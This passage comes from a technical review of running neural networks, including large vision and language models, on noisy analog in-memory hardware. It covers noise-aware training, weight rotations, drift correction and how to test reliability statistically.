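| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.24 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Clothing, simple | 0.30 | 2.42 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Clothing, LeNet-5 | 0.09 | 2.36 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| House numbers, simple | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
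| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.15 | 1.68 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 0.33 | 2.11 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Speech, simple | 0.18 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Speech, CNN-S | 0.24 | 3.73 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

Training with noise raised the tolerance for additive noise by a factor of 4.5 to 26, but the tolerance for multiplicative noise by a factor of only 2 to 4. No network reached a midpoint of 1 for multiplicative noise, the level at which each neuron's SNR cannot exceed 1.

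These levels only compare networks. A classifier at its midpoint is useless in practice, and a usable system has to stay far below it.

Training with additive noise also helps larger networks. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues found that it raised the midpoint of VGG-11, a deeper image classifier, from 0.15 to 2.96 and that of ResNet-18 from 0.49 to 3.02. Training for low-precision numbers instead helped much less, and combining the two methods was no better than training with noise alone.

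The layer-by-layer measurements also show which layers benefit most from repeated runs. Borras and colleagues compared running every layer twice with running sensitive layers more often and robust ones once, keeping the total number of runs the same. Without retraining, the accuracy of a noisy digit classifier rose from 68.2% to 87.1%, and that of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.2% to 62.4%.

### Larger weights against additive noise

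A network can strengthen its signal against additive noise by learning larger weights. Borras and colleagues tested this by training LeNet-5 with noise, both with weights limited to between −1 and 1 and with no limit. With batch normalization, the unlimited weights were on average 13 to 51 times as large as the limited ones, depending on the layer, and the network with unlimited weights tolerated more noise. Without batch normalization, the weights hardly differed in size.

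Batch normalization rescales the signal and the noise together after the noise has entered, so the next layer receives a signal of normal size with less noise in it. Without this rescaling, growth would multiply from layer to layer. Five layers with weights 30 times as large would make the final outputs 24 million times as large, which would probably make training unstable.

Batch normalization did not suppress the growth of the measured weights, although Klein, who worked on the Walking Noise experiments, writes in his thesis that it does. He is right that it removes the benefit of larger weights in some places, because the weights can't change the size of the signal relative to noise that enters after the rescaling. Batch normalization therefore helped LeNet-5 against additive noise in all four tasks but made the simple network less tolerant in all five.

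On a real chip, larger weights help only until the signal fills the range of the memory cells and converters. Zhou and colleagues observed that training enlarges a network's weights when the simulated noise has a fixed size, so they clipped the weights. Joshi and colleagues also clipped the weights, and recalculated the noise from the largest weight after every step. Rasch and colleagues, whose simulated arrays have fixed ranges, found that additive noise at the outputs was still among the most harmful errors after training.

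### Zero or not zero against multiplicative noise

Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with them. But when Borras and colleagues added it to one layer of LeNet-5 at a time during training, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 percentage points for some layers, even at a standard deviation of 10¹⁰.

The network did this by dividing the layer's outputs into two groups, zeros and large values. Multiplying by a random gain leaves a zero unchanged but turns a value of 0.5 into a random number, typically around five billion in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The exact size of that number carries no information, but later layers can still distinguish it from zero, because the chance that it is less than a hundredth of its typical size is about 0.8%. Each neuron then transmits one bit, an effect Borras and colleagues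 call self-binarization.

To check this explanation, they replaced every value near zero with exactly zero and every large value with the average of its group. Accuracy hardly changed, so the network had been using only the difference between the groups.

Self-binarization depends on batch normalization, which rescales values in the billions to a normal size. Without batch normalization, accuracy dropped to a plateau as the noise rose and then fell to random guessing. Self-binarization also fails in the last layers, where no normalization follows to help decode the two groups, so the extreme tolerance disappears when noise enters every layer. To use the effect, a designer would have to protect the last layers, for example by running them digitally.

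### When both kinds of noise are present

Additive noise can weaken this defense because it turns the zeros into random numbers. Borras and colleagues, and Klein in his thesis, examined the fifth layer of LeNet-5 with both kinds of noise and found that the outcome depends on which kind comes first.

If the multiplicative noise comes first, the random gain leaves zeros at zero and makes large values much larger. The additive noise then blurs the two groups but doesn't merge them. The network's accuracy stayed high until the additive noise was almost ten times as strong as the multiplicative noise. If the additive noise comes first, the gain also magnifies the disturbed zeros. When both kinds of noise were strong, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

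Klein concludes that an accelerator with strong additive noise could remain usable if its calculation introduced multiplicative noise first. This advice is doubtful for real hardware. In the simulation, a random gain with a standard deviation of 1,000 also amplifies the signal about a thousandfold, with no physical penalty. A steady amplifier with the same gain would raise the signal above the additive noise just as well, without distorting it randomly. In a physical circuit, either kind of gain would soon push the signal to the maximum voltage.

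Real networks also contain both orders. Within each optical neuron of Semenova and colleagues, additive noise follows multiplicative noise. But each neuron also receives additive noise from the previous layer and applies its gain to that noise.

### Why the two rankings differ

Borras and colleagues found that their networks tolerated less multiplicative than additive noise when every layer was noisy. In a 2026 study of sigmoid networks, Maksimov and colleagues found that multiplicative noise did less harm than additive noise when the noise entered after the activation function. The networks differed in signal size, training and where the noise entered, so the two results don't contradict each other.

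At equal σ, multiplicative noise is stronger than additive noise only when the signal x is larger than 1, and a sigmoid's output never exceeds 1. In the ReLU networks, batch normalization gives signals a typical size of about 1, so the two kinds of noise are roughly equal.

Walking Noise reports mixed results for networks trained without noise. Across ten combinations of task and network, each tested with and without batch normalization, additive noise did more harm in 11 cases and multiplicative noise in 8, with one tie. Four of the five simple networks without batch normalization were more sensitive to multiplicative noise, as one would expect if their signals are well above 1.

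Training with noise raised the tolerance for additive noise so much more than for multiplicative noise that multiplicative noise became the more harmful kind in all 20 cases. Maksimov and colleagues trained their networks without noise, so training did not push the weights to grow.

They also injected noise into one hidden layer at a time, whereas Borras and colleagues injected it into all of them, including the last layers, where self-binarization fails. Neither ranking is a general rule, so for a particular device a designer has to compare D_A with D_M·x² at the signal sizes that occur in the network.

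### When the real noise differs from the simulated noise

Small mismatches between the noise in training and the noise in use do little harm. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by only about 0.1 percentage points when the noise level varied by 20% over time, between cells or both. Larger mismatches are more serious. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with one fixed level of additive noise and tested them with σ between 0.1 and 3. Accuracy was highest near the training level and fell when the noise was either weaker or stronger.

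Less noise can also reduce accuracy, although the sigmoid classifier in the 2025 study improved when the noise fell. Batch normalization is a likely reason for the drop in accuracy. It divides each signal by a typical size recorded during training, and that size includes the noise. If signal and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the recorded size is 1.41. Once the noise is gone, the network still divides by 1.41, so its signals come out 29% too small.

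To make the networks less sensitive to the noise level, Wang and colleagues drew a new level for each training input instead of using a fixed one. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at a fixed level reached 72.3% of the accuracy of networks trained at exactly the right level for each test, measured over the whole range of noise levels. Varying the level during training raised that share to 97.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the share rose from 38.5% to 89.9%. According to Klein, a spread of about 40% of the expected noise level worked best, because a larger spread lowered accuracy at the expected level. These results come from simulations with additive Gaussian noise, so they don't cover devices with other forms of noise.

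Random noise in training also doesn't prepare a network for errors that all go in the same direction. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, drift reduced the conductances by about a fifth within 1,000 seconds, and accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Rescaling each layer's output by one measured factor kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day. Recalculating the recorded sizes in batch normalization kept it above 93.5%.

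The best training method may depend on how noisy the device is. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares training with random weight noise to sharpness-aware training, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. In simulations of real memory types, sharpness-aware training did better on flash cells with little noise, and training with random noise did better on noisier resistive cells. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) argues that most methods rely on rough noise models for specific hardware and give little insight into when training can compensate for an error.

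### Cost and data

Noise-aware training takes extra computing time, but starting from an already trained network reduces it. Joshi and colleagues needed eight passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, and Zhou and colleagues used 30 passes, which meant processing about 39 million images. Wang and colleagues used 400 passes through smaller datasets. One training run can serve many chips if the noise model is general enough. Training on the chip, as Kern did, accounts for that chip's real errors, but Joshi and colleagues point out that every network would then need training on every chip.

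The method also needs suitable training data, but a company that downloads a finished model often receives only the weights. Distillation could ease this problem because the teacher can supply target probabilities for unlabeled inputs, but those inputs still have to resemble the ones the network will process in use.

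## How do large vision and language models perform on analog hardware?

Large pretrained models can lose nearly all their accuracy on simulated analog arrays. They recover most of it if designers store the same weights in a different form or retrain the model with noise. The evidence from real chips is narrower, because the chips computed only the weighted sums and digital hardware did the rest.

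### When unmodified models collapse

In simulations from November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta placed the weights of pretrained models on arrays of 512 by 512 resistive memory cells with 6-bit ADCs. Their noise model comes from fits to metal-oxide devices and covers programming error, read noise and drift. One day after programming, the image transformer ViT-B/16 classified 37.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% on digital hardware. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%.

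The cells were fairly precise. For ViT-B/16, the typical weight error after one day was about 3.3% of the largest weight in the array, or roughly 4 bits of precision. All the cells in an array share one scale, with the largest weight set to the maximum conductance and the others in proportion. But most weights are much smaller than the largest one, so the error is large relative to them. If the largest weight is 1 and a typical weight is 0.05, an error of 0.033 is two-thirds of the typical weight. If the largest weight were only 0.4, the same cells would have an error of 0.013, about a quarter of the typical weight.

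Phase-change memory has the same problem. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives the formula for programming error that Le Gallo and colleagues fitted to their 64-core chip. It yields these errors:

| Weight, relative to the largest in its column | Error, relative to the largest weight | Error, relative to the weight itself |
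|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 1.8% | 91% |

The absolute error shrinks with the weight but never reaches zero, so small weights nearly disappear in it.

A few large outputs cause a similar problem at the ADC, because they force it to cover a wide range in coarse steps. A separate range for each column would help, but would require reference circuits about as large as the ADC itself.

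Language models also have extreme inputs. In one early layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the largest input value is 17,616 for the token that opens every prompt and 9.0 for the other tokens. Including the first token makes the DAC range almost four times as wide. Since this token is always the same, Karfakis and Gupta process it digitally in advance and store the result. In a simulation with phase-change memory, this step alone lowered perplexity from about 229 to 22.

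### Spreading out the large values

Karfakis and Gupta then change the numbers on the array without changing what the layer computes. For a weight matrix W and an input x, they use the identity:

W·x = Rᵀ·(R·W·Sᵀ)·(S·(x − μ)) + W·μ

Here μ is the average input, measured beforehand on sample data. R and S are rotations, which mix the values in a list but preserve the sum of their squares, and Rᵀ and Sᵀ undo them. The calculation has four steps:

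1. Digital circuits subtract μ from the input, as described earlier.
2. They apply S to the result, which spreads large inputs over many rows.
3. The array, which stores R·W·Sᵀ instead of W, multiplies the rotated input by these weights, and the ADCs read the columns.
4. Digital circuits apply Rᵀ to the readings and add the precomputed W·μ.

The rotations use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. One such matrix for four values subtracts each value from half the sum of all four. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (−4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the range the ADC has to cover. Applying it again restores (8, 0, 0, 0). Rotating a block of 256 values reduces a single isolated peak to a sixteenth of its size. These rotations need only additions, subtractions and simple rescaling, and even the most accurate versions added less than 1% to the models' operations.

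With the complete method, ViT-B/16 recovered to 82.9% and Phi-4 to 72.2%, both within 2.2 points of their digital accuracy.

The choice of Hadamard matrix matters when all columns share an error. The matrix above leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but the most common kind of Hadamard matrix turns it into (2, 0, 0, 0), which concentrates the shared error in one output. In a simulation where the chip subtracted a fixed reference from every column, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7% with the kind of matrix above and 0.0% with the most common kind.

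The input rotation also has to stay within one tile. If it mixes inputs from several tiles, a single large input raises the outputs of all those tiles, so every ADC in them needs a wider range. Mixing across tiles increased the ADC error by 24% in the affected layers of Phi-3-mini and by 62% in those of Llama-3.2-1B.

### Which errors the rotations reduce

Rotations reduce rounding and clipping in the converters and the effect of errors in the cells. The two rotations together lowered the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B. In one group of layers, the output rotation lowered the ratio of the largest ADC input to the typical one about fourfold. Subtracting the mean matters less for ViT-B/16, where the fixed part makes up only 8% of the squared input. Leaving out this step changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point.

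Rotations help by fitting a stronger signal into the same range, so they work best against errors whose size is fixed relative to that range, such as ADC rounding. They don't average the noise away, because undoing a rotation preserves the total squared error. If each weight's error were exactly proportional to the weight, the total error variance would depend on the sum of the squared weights, which the output rotation doesn't change. Rotations also don't remove drift that weakens all the cells equally, so for phase-change memory Karfakis and Gupta rescale each layer by one measured factor, as Joshi and colleagues did.

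ViT-B/16 on simulated phase-change memory shows how the two error sources combine:

| ADC precision | Unmodified | With mean subtraction and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| 6 bits | 44.1% | 82.2% |
| 8 bits | 44.4% | 82.5% |

Going from 6 to 8 bits hardly helps the unmodified model, so most of the remaining loss comes from the cells.

Karfakis and Gupta also varied the strength of the cell noise, using resistive memory with 8-bit ADCs five days after programming. At half the usual noise, the unmodified ViT-B/16 was close to its digital accuracy, and only the full method improved on it. At the usual noise level, the method raised accuracy from 24.8% to 82.9%. At twice the usual noise, most of the gain required the most complete versions of the method, which also need the most digital computation.

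Smaller language models recovered less. With 4-bit ADCs and resistive memory, the average scores on the four tests were:

| Model | Unmodified | With the method | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2% | 42.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.7% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.9% | 61.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 70.9% | 74.4% |

The Phi scores come from smaller samples of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6-bit results above. If guessing gives a score of 25%, Phi-4 kept 93% of its margin over guessing, and Llama-3.2-1B kept 68%.

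### Retraining language models with noise

Noise-aware training is harder for language models than for image classifiers because the language models' original training data is usually unavailable. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) had each model write its own training text, 20 billion tokens in all, which is less than 1% of the amount used to train such models originally. They then trained a noisy copy with the clean model as its teacher, adding random errors of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each column and clipping outlying weights after every training step.

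They tested the models in simulation with the programming error of Le Gallo's phase-change chip. These are the average scores on nine tests and the scores on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Digital | Unmodified, with noise | Retrained, with noise and 8-bit converters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, average | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 79.9% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
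| Llama-3.2-1B, average | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

Scores fell most on the mathematics problems, probably because an early mistake affects all the later steps. Retraining also made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score across ten random draws of the programming error fell from 8.1 points to 1.0.

Noise can also change how often a model refuses harmful prompts. The unmodified Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful test prompts without noise and 73% with it, while the retrained version refused 81% with noise. But the refusal rates with noise varied by several percentage points between noise draws, and Llama-3.2-1B showed no such drop.

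Clipping the weights improved the models' robustness more than adding noise did. Clipping works much like a rotation, because both reduce the largest weight, which lets the chip store the other weights with larger conductances. This explains why rotations, which need no training, can come close to retraining. Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the noise of Büchel and colleagues and compared scores on four tests. Phi-3-mini reached 78.4% with rotations and 79.7% with retraining, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 42.8% and 45.5%. The comparison is approximate because Karfakis and Gupta had to increase the noise by 10% to match the published scores of the unmodified models.

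Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 older-generation graphics processors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) proposes a less computationally demanding approach, which trains only small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also sends the few input channels with persistently large values through a separate, more precise path, so that they no longer set the scale for the others.

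### Keeping attention on target

In attention, each token draws on the others in shares that add up to 1. *ABNAT* (October 2026) traces much of the damage from noise to changes in these shares. In a small image transformer with 12 blocks, the noisy model's shares stayed close to the clean model's through block 8, then diverged sharply in the last four.

ABNAT therefore adds a penalty during training whenever the noisy model's attention differs from that of its clean copy. The noisy model also learns from the correct answers and from the clean copy's output probabilities. The researchers simulated 8-bit weights with one cell per bit. Each cell's error was proportional to its conductance, with a relative standard deviation σ, and the simulation also included errors from the readout circuits. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, was:

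| σ | Unmodified | Noise-aware training | Also copying the clean outputs | ABNAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 10.1% | 71.5% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

At σ = 20%, ABNAT beats plain noise-aware training by 11.28 points. About 3.6 of those points come from copying the clean outputs, and the other 7.7 come from the attention penalty.

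The researchers also report a correlation of 0.96 between the change in attention and the loss of accuracy. That alone doesn't show that one causes the other, because stronger noise increases both. The gain from the penalty is better evidence of a causal link. But stable attention isn't enough to preserve accuracy, because a model trained only to copy the clean attention reached 12.9% at σ = 20%. Since every block was noisy, the large changes in the last blocks may have started in earlier ones. Applying the penalty to just the last four blocks lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points and halved the extra training time, from 83% to 41%.

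The results for language models are much weaker. At σ = 20%, an attention penalty lowered the perplexity of Pythia-2.8B from 2,330 to 941. A perplexity of 941 is roughly equivalent to choosing each token from 941 equally likely options, so the model would still be useless for writing text.

### Writing word by word or in rounds

Diffusion language models, which fill in a text over many rounds, tolerate weight errors better than models that write from left to right. The earlier comparison of LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B did not settle whether the difference came from their training. In *Beyond Autoregression* (November 2026), Feng and colleagues also trained pairs of small models, one of each kind, under matched conditions and ran their weighted sums on the cluster of 16 flash chips. The loss rose by 1.14% for the left-to-right model and 0.84% for the diffusion model at 45 million weights, and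 by 0.75% and 0.19% at 125 million.

They put the effective weight error on the chips at 15% of each weight and estimated how much error each model could tolerate before its quality fell by 2%:

| Size | Left to right | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | 19% | 27% |
| 125 million weights | 28% | 58% |
| 8 billion weights | 3% | 9% |

The limits for the small models are based on loss and those for the large models on GSM8K accuracy, so they can be compared between the two columns but not between small and large models. The diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much error, but the chips' 15% error is above the limit for both large models.

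A larger simulation tested two diffusion models and two left-to-right models on eight tests. The errors were proportional to the weights and stayed fixed throughout each test. Without noise, the left-to-right models were more accurate on average. They had lost that lead at an error of 10%, and at 30% the diffusion models led by 20 to 45 points.

More rounds make a diffusion model more robust, at a price. LLaDA-8B solved these shares of the GSM8K problems:

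| Rounds | Digital | With analog chips | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.41 J |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 0.80 J |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 1.59 J |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 3.15 J |

Increasing the number of rounds from 64 to 512 reduces the loss caused by noise from 15 points to 3, but it uses nearly eight times the energy, which gives up some of the savings that make analog hardware attractive.

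### Generating images

Image diffusion models start with random pixels and remove a little of the randomness in each round. In *ASSERT* (September 2026), Feng and colleagues simulated these models with noise fit to flash chips. They measured image quality with the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Over 100 rounds, noise in the first 20 harmed image quality far more than noise in the last 20.

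The early rounds determine the overall structure of the image, and every later round builds on it. The weight errors stay the same in every round, so their effects can push the image in the same direction each time instead of averaging out.

ASSERT adds random numbers to the image in the early rounds and gradually stops. Because these numbers change the image, the same weight errors affect it differently each time, which should make their effects less aligned. With weight noise of 0.08, the FID on pictures of faces, churches and bedrooms was 2.4 to 2.6 times lower than with a process that adds no randomness. ASSERT needs no retraining or additional runs of the network.

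The researchers measured only image quality, so the explanation is still untested. The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to text. In *Beyond Autoregression*, language models did no better with new weight errors in every round than with fixed errors.

### Precision where it counts

Some models run on real chips without a severe loss of performance. In *NANQ*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) computed the weighted sums on flash memory chips and the rest on a separate digital processor. Without retraining, the image transformer ViT-Base reached 84.7% accuracy, against 85.1% on digital hardware. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 6.9 to 7.5. Unlike Karfakis and Gupta, they gave each output channel its own weight scale and each token its own input scale, so an outlier affected fewer numbers. They also used a different type of memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much the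 finer scales helped.

Their measurements also show when extra precision stops being useful. Each additional bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to a quarter but leaves the cell noise unchanged. For example, if the variance at 3 bits is 4 units from rounding and 1 unit from cell noise, the total falls from 5 to 2, 1.25 and 1.06 at 4, 5 and 6 bits. Llama-3.2-3B followed a similar pattern, with perplexity falling from 13.6 at 3 bits per weight (not counting the sign) to 8.2, 7.6 and 7.5 at 4, 5 and 6 bits.

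NANQ spaces the weight levels more closely where the measured noise is low, which on these chips means among the small weights. At 3 bits, this reduced perplexity from 13.6 to 8.6. Layers also differ in how many bits they can use before noise hides any further improvement. Choosing each layer's precision separately gave most of the available gain at an average of 3.2 to 3.8 bits.

Designers can divide up ADC precision in the same way. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, consider arrays that add up charge on capacitors, where they regard analog noise as largely solved and ADC rounding as the main error. A column that adds up 256 independent products needs a range 256 times as wide as a single product, but its output typically varies only 16 times as much, so most of the ADC's levels go unused. Raising the resolution everywhere would help, but an ADC's energy use grows exponentially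 with resolution. The researchers therefore estimate how much rounding in each output would hurt the model, group outputs of similar sensitivity on the same arrays, and use high resolution only for the sensitive groups. Their energy model predicts about seven times the efficiency of 8-bit digital hardware for the weighted sums, at almost the same accuracy. This result is calculated for one kind of array and leaves out cell noise.

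Other designs keep the most sensitive parts of a model digital. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* runs attention and the other parts that process every token digitally, since they hold only 5% to 6% of the weights. It also keeps the experts with the largest weights digital, because programming error grows with the size of the weights. With DeepSeekMoE (16 billion weights) and OLMoE (7 billion), this choice of experts preserved accuracy better than earlier selection rules. The noise model combines programming error with converter rounding.

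Running attention on analog arrays adds a source of error, because the chip has to write data about earlier tokens into its cells while the model runs. According to *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026), noise in the data for the first and most recent tokens does the most harm.

A system can also choose between analog and digital hardware while it runs. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (Tan and Isoaho, 2026) bases this choice on the noise level, the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token. In a simulation with Gaussian noise, the estimated computing cost was 45% lower than with 16-bit digital hardware, while perplexity rose by about 8.2%. Tan and Isoaho have not yet tested the method with noise measured on a real device.

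## How should the reliability of an analog system be tested?

A good test runs every input many times on several programmed copies of the network, and repeats this at several points after programming. It reports the average, the spread, and the results from the worst copies. A single accuracy score, measured on one chip at one moment, doesn't show how another chip will behave or how the same chip will behave a month later.

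### Runs, copies and time

Errors fixed when a chip is programmed make its accuracy less predictable than noise that changes during the test. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) simulated an image classifier on phase-change memory and tuned each noise source until each reduced average accuracy by the same amount. Over 1,000 repetitions, accuracy varied more with the fixed errors than with the changing noise. Changing noise hurts some images and helps others, so much of its effect averages out over a test set, while a bad programming error affects every image.

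The spread of scores between copies of a model can matter more than the average score. When Büchel and colleagues retrained Phi-3-mini with noise, the standard deviation of its GSM8K score across simulated copies fell from 8.1 points to 1.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst 1% of copies score below about 40% without retraining and below about 69% with it. That cutoff rises by about 29 points, while the average rises by 13.

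A test needs several chips, because writing the weights into the same chip again produces a new programming error but leaves its weak cells and mismatched converters unchanged. Cores on the same chip can also differ. On the 64-core chip of Le Gallo and colleagues, more than 99% of the cells worked as intended in 63 cores, but only 98.4% did in the other. In simulations with *NeuroSim V1.5*, cells stuck at one value reduced accuracy more than variation between cells or drift did.

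A test should also record the answer to each input to reveal disagreement between runs. Le Gallo and colleagues ran a network that captions pictures, and its average scores on the chip almost matched those in software. But some pictures got different captions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The following plan covers all of these differences, plus temperature:

| What varies | How to test it | What to report |
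|---|---|---|
| Noise between runs | Repeat every input, with pauses between some runs | Error rate of each input and share of inputs with changing answers |
| Programming error and chip defects | Program several chips, each more than once | Mean, standard deviation and lowest scores |
| Drift | Test after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and so on | Accuracy at each time, with and without correction |
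| Temperature | Test at both ends of the operating range | Accuracy at each temperature |

Pauses between test runs are necessary because much of the noise in memory cells changes slowly. A thousand runs within a second share nearly the same error from this noise, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

With 1,000 inputs, 20 runs, 20 copies and 5 points in time, the plan takes 2 million runs. At a millisecond each, that is about half an hour of computing, so most of the test is spent waiting for drift.

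Test inputs should come from the intended task, because easier tasks make hardware look more reliable. In NeuroSim's simulations, a small network that sorted pictures into ten classes kept reasonable accuracy until the cells varied by 20%. Accuracy dropped significantly at 10% for a larger network with a hundred classes, and at 5% for ResNet-50 with a thousand. *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise* (Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict which inputs are vulnerable to noise, which could help testers choose which to repeat most often.

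### How many error-free runs are enough

Suppose an input fails with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives:

n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The exact numbers are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free runs needed |
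|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A single failure weakens the conclusion. After 3,000 runs with one failure, the 95% limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The confidence applies to each input separately. If 100 inputs each fail in 0.1% of runs, about five of them will show no errors in 3,000 runs each.

An analog system should be tested on many copies of the chip, because each copy has its own programming errors, and running one chip millions of times doesn't reveal the errors in the others. If ten out of ten copies are good, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 26% of all copies are bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 good copies out of 299. Few laboratories can program that many chips, so most have to simulate the majority of the copies, and a simulation leaves out any defect that its noise model doesn't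 include.

### Searching for the worst copy

Testers can also search for the worst case directly. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* describes a search for the combination of weight errors that lowers accuracy most, while keeping each error within the limit the chip enforces when it checks its cells after writing. For representative networks, the search found combinations that produced error rates close to 100%. The average over 100,000 random simulations looked stable, but none of those simulations produced failures nearly as severe.

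The search finds how much harm an error can do, but not how likely that harm is. With millions of weights, a random error almost never points in the most harmful direction. The paper therefore recommends a more practical measure, the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of copies reach. By the rule above, a test needs 299 copies for a 95% chance of including at least one from that worst 1%.

Methods that raise the average did surprisingly little for the worst case. To protect the weak copies, the paper suggests ranking the weights by how much an error in each would raise the loss, then checking and rewriting only the most sensitive ones, because checking every cell would take too much time and energy.

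### Drift and its correction

In phase-change memory, conductance falls with time t after programming according to a power law:

G(t) = G(t₀)·(t/t₀)^(−ν)

G(t₀) is the conductance at the first measurement, and the drift exponent ν sets the speed. Joshi and colleagues found an average ν of about 0.06 and first measured their cells 25 seconds after programming. In newer cells with a conducting film, Syed and colleagues measured a median of 0.006. The formula gives these conductances, relative to the value after 25 seconds:

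| Time after programming | ν = 0.06 | ν = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 80% | 98% |
| 1 day | 61% | 95% |
| 1 year | 43% | 92% |

With ν = 0.06, each tenfold increase in time reduces the remaining conductance by 13%, so the test plan spaces its measurements by factors of ten.

In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, losing a fifth of the signal was enough to reduce accuracy to chance within about 1,000 seconds. A shared gain error alone would not have changed the ranking of the outputs. But batch normalization subtracts an average recorded during training and adds a learned constant, and neither shrinks with the signal. This mismatch recurs in successive layers.

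The simplest correction uses one factor per layer. The chip regularly applies a fixed voltage to some of its columns, adds up their currents and divides the total by the total measured just after programming. If the ratio is 0.8, digital circuits divide the layer's outputs by 0.8. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It adds no overhead during normal use, because the chip can merge the factor into the batch normalization.

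Dividing the output by a single factor corrects a gain error shared by all cells, but it leaves the differences between cells, which cancellation makes large relative to the output. Suppose the positive products in a column add up to 6 and the negative ones to −5, so the correct output is 1. If all cells drop to 80%, the column gives 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 restores the 1. Now suppose the array as a whole still drops to 80%, but in this column the cells with positive weights keep 85% and those with negative weights 75%. The column then gives 5.1 − 3.75 = 1.35, and dividing by 0.8 gives 1.69 instead of 1.

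These differences grow with time because each cell has its own exponent. If the exponents typically differ by 0.01, the conductances differ by about 4% after 1,000 seconds, 8% after a day and 14% after a year. Le Gallo and colleagues found that the error of their chip kept growing despite the correction. Rescaling also amplifies additive noise. After a day at ν = 0.06, dividing the output by 0.61 makes the converter's error 1.6 times as large.

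Recalculating the means and variances stored in batch normalization removes more of the error than the single factor does, because it corrects each output channel separately. It requires sample inputs that resemble those in use, and Joshi and colleagues used 2,600 training images. In their simulation of a larger classifier with a thousand classes, accuracy after a year was 7 percentage points higher with this method than with the single factor.

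Temperature causes a similar problem. Syed and colleagues found that the conductance of the disordered material rises exponentially with temperature. By their formula, warming from 25 to 35 degrees Celsius raises conductance by about 44%, or by about 13% in cells with the film. Cells in the crystalline state change less with temperature, so a single correction factor can't work for the whole array.

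### Sixty days on floating-gate cells

*Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues, July 2026) extends the evidence to two months and to floating-gate cells. These cells store weights as trapped charge, like flash memory, and the charge slowly leaks away. The team measured the cells at room temperature 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. The leakage made the currents rise, unlike in phase-change memory.

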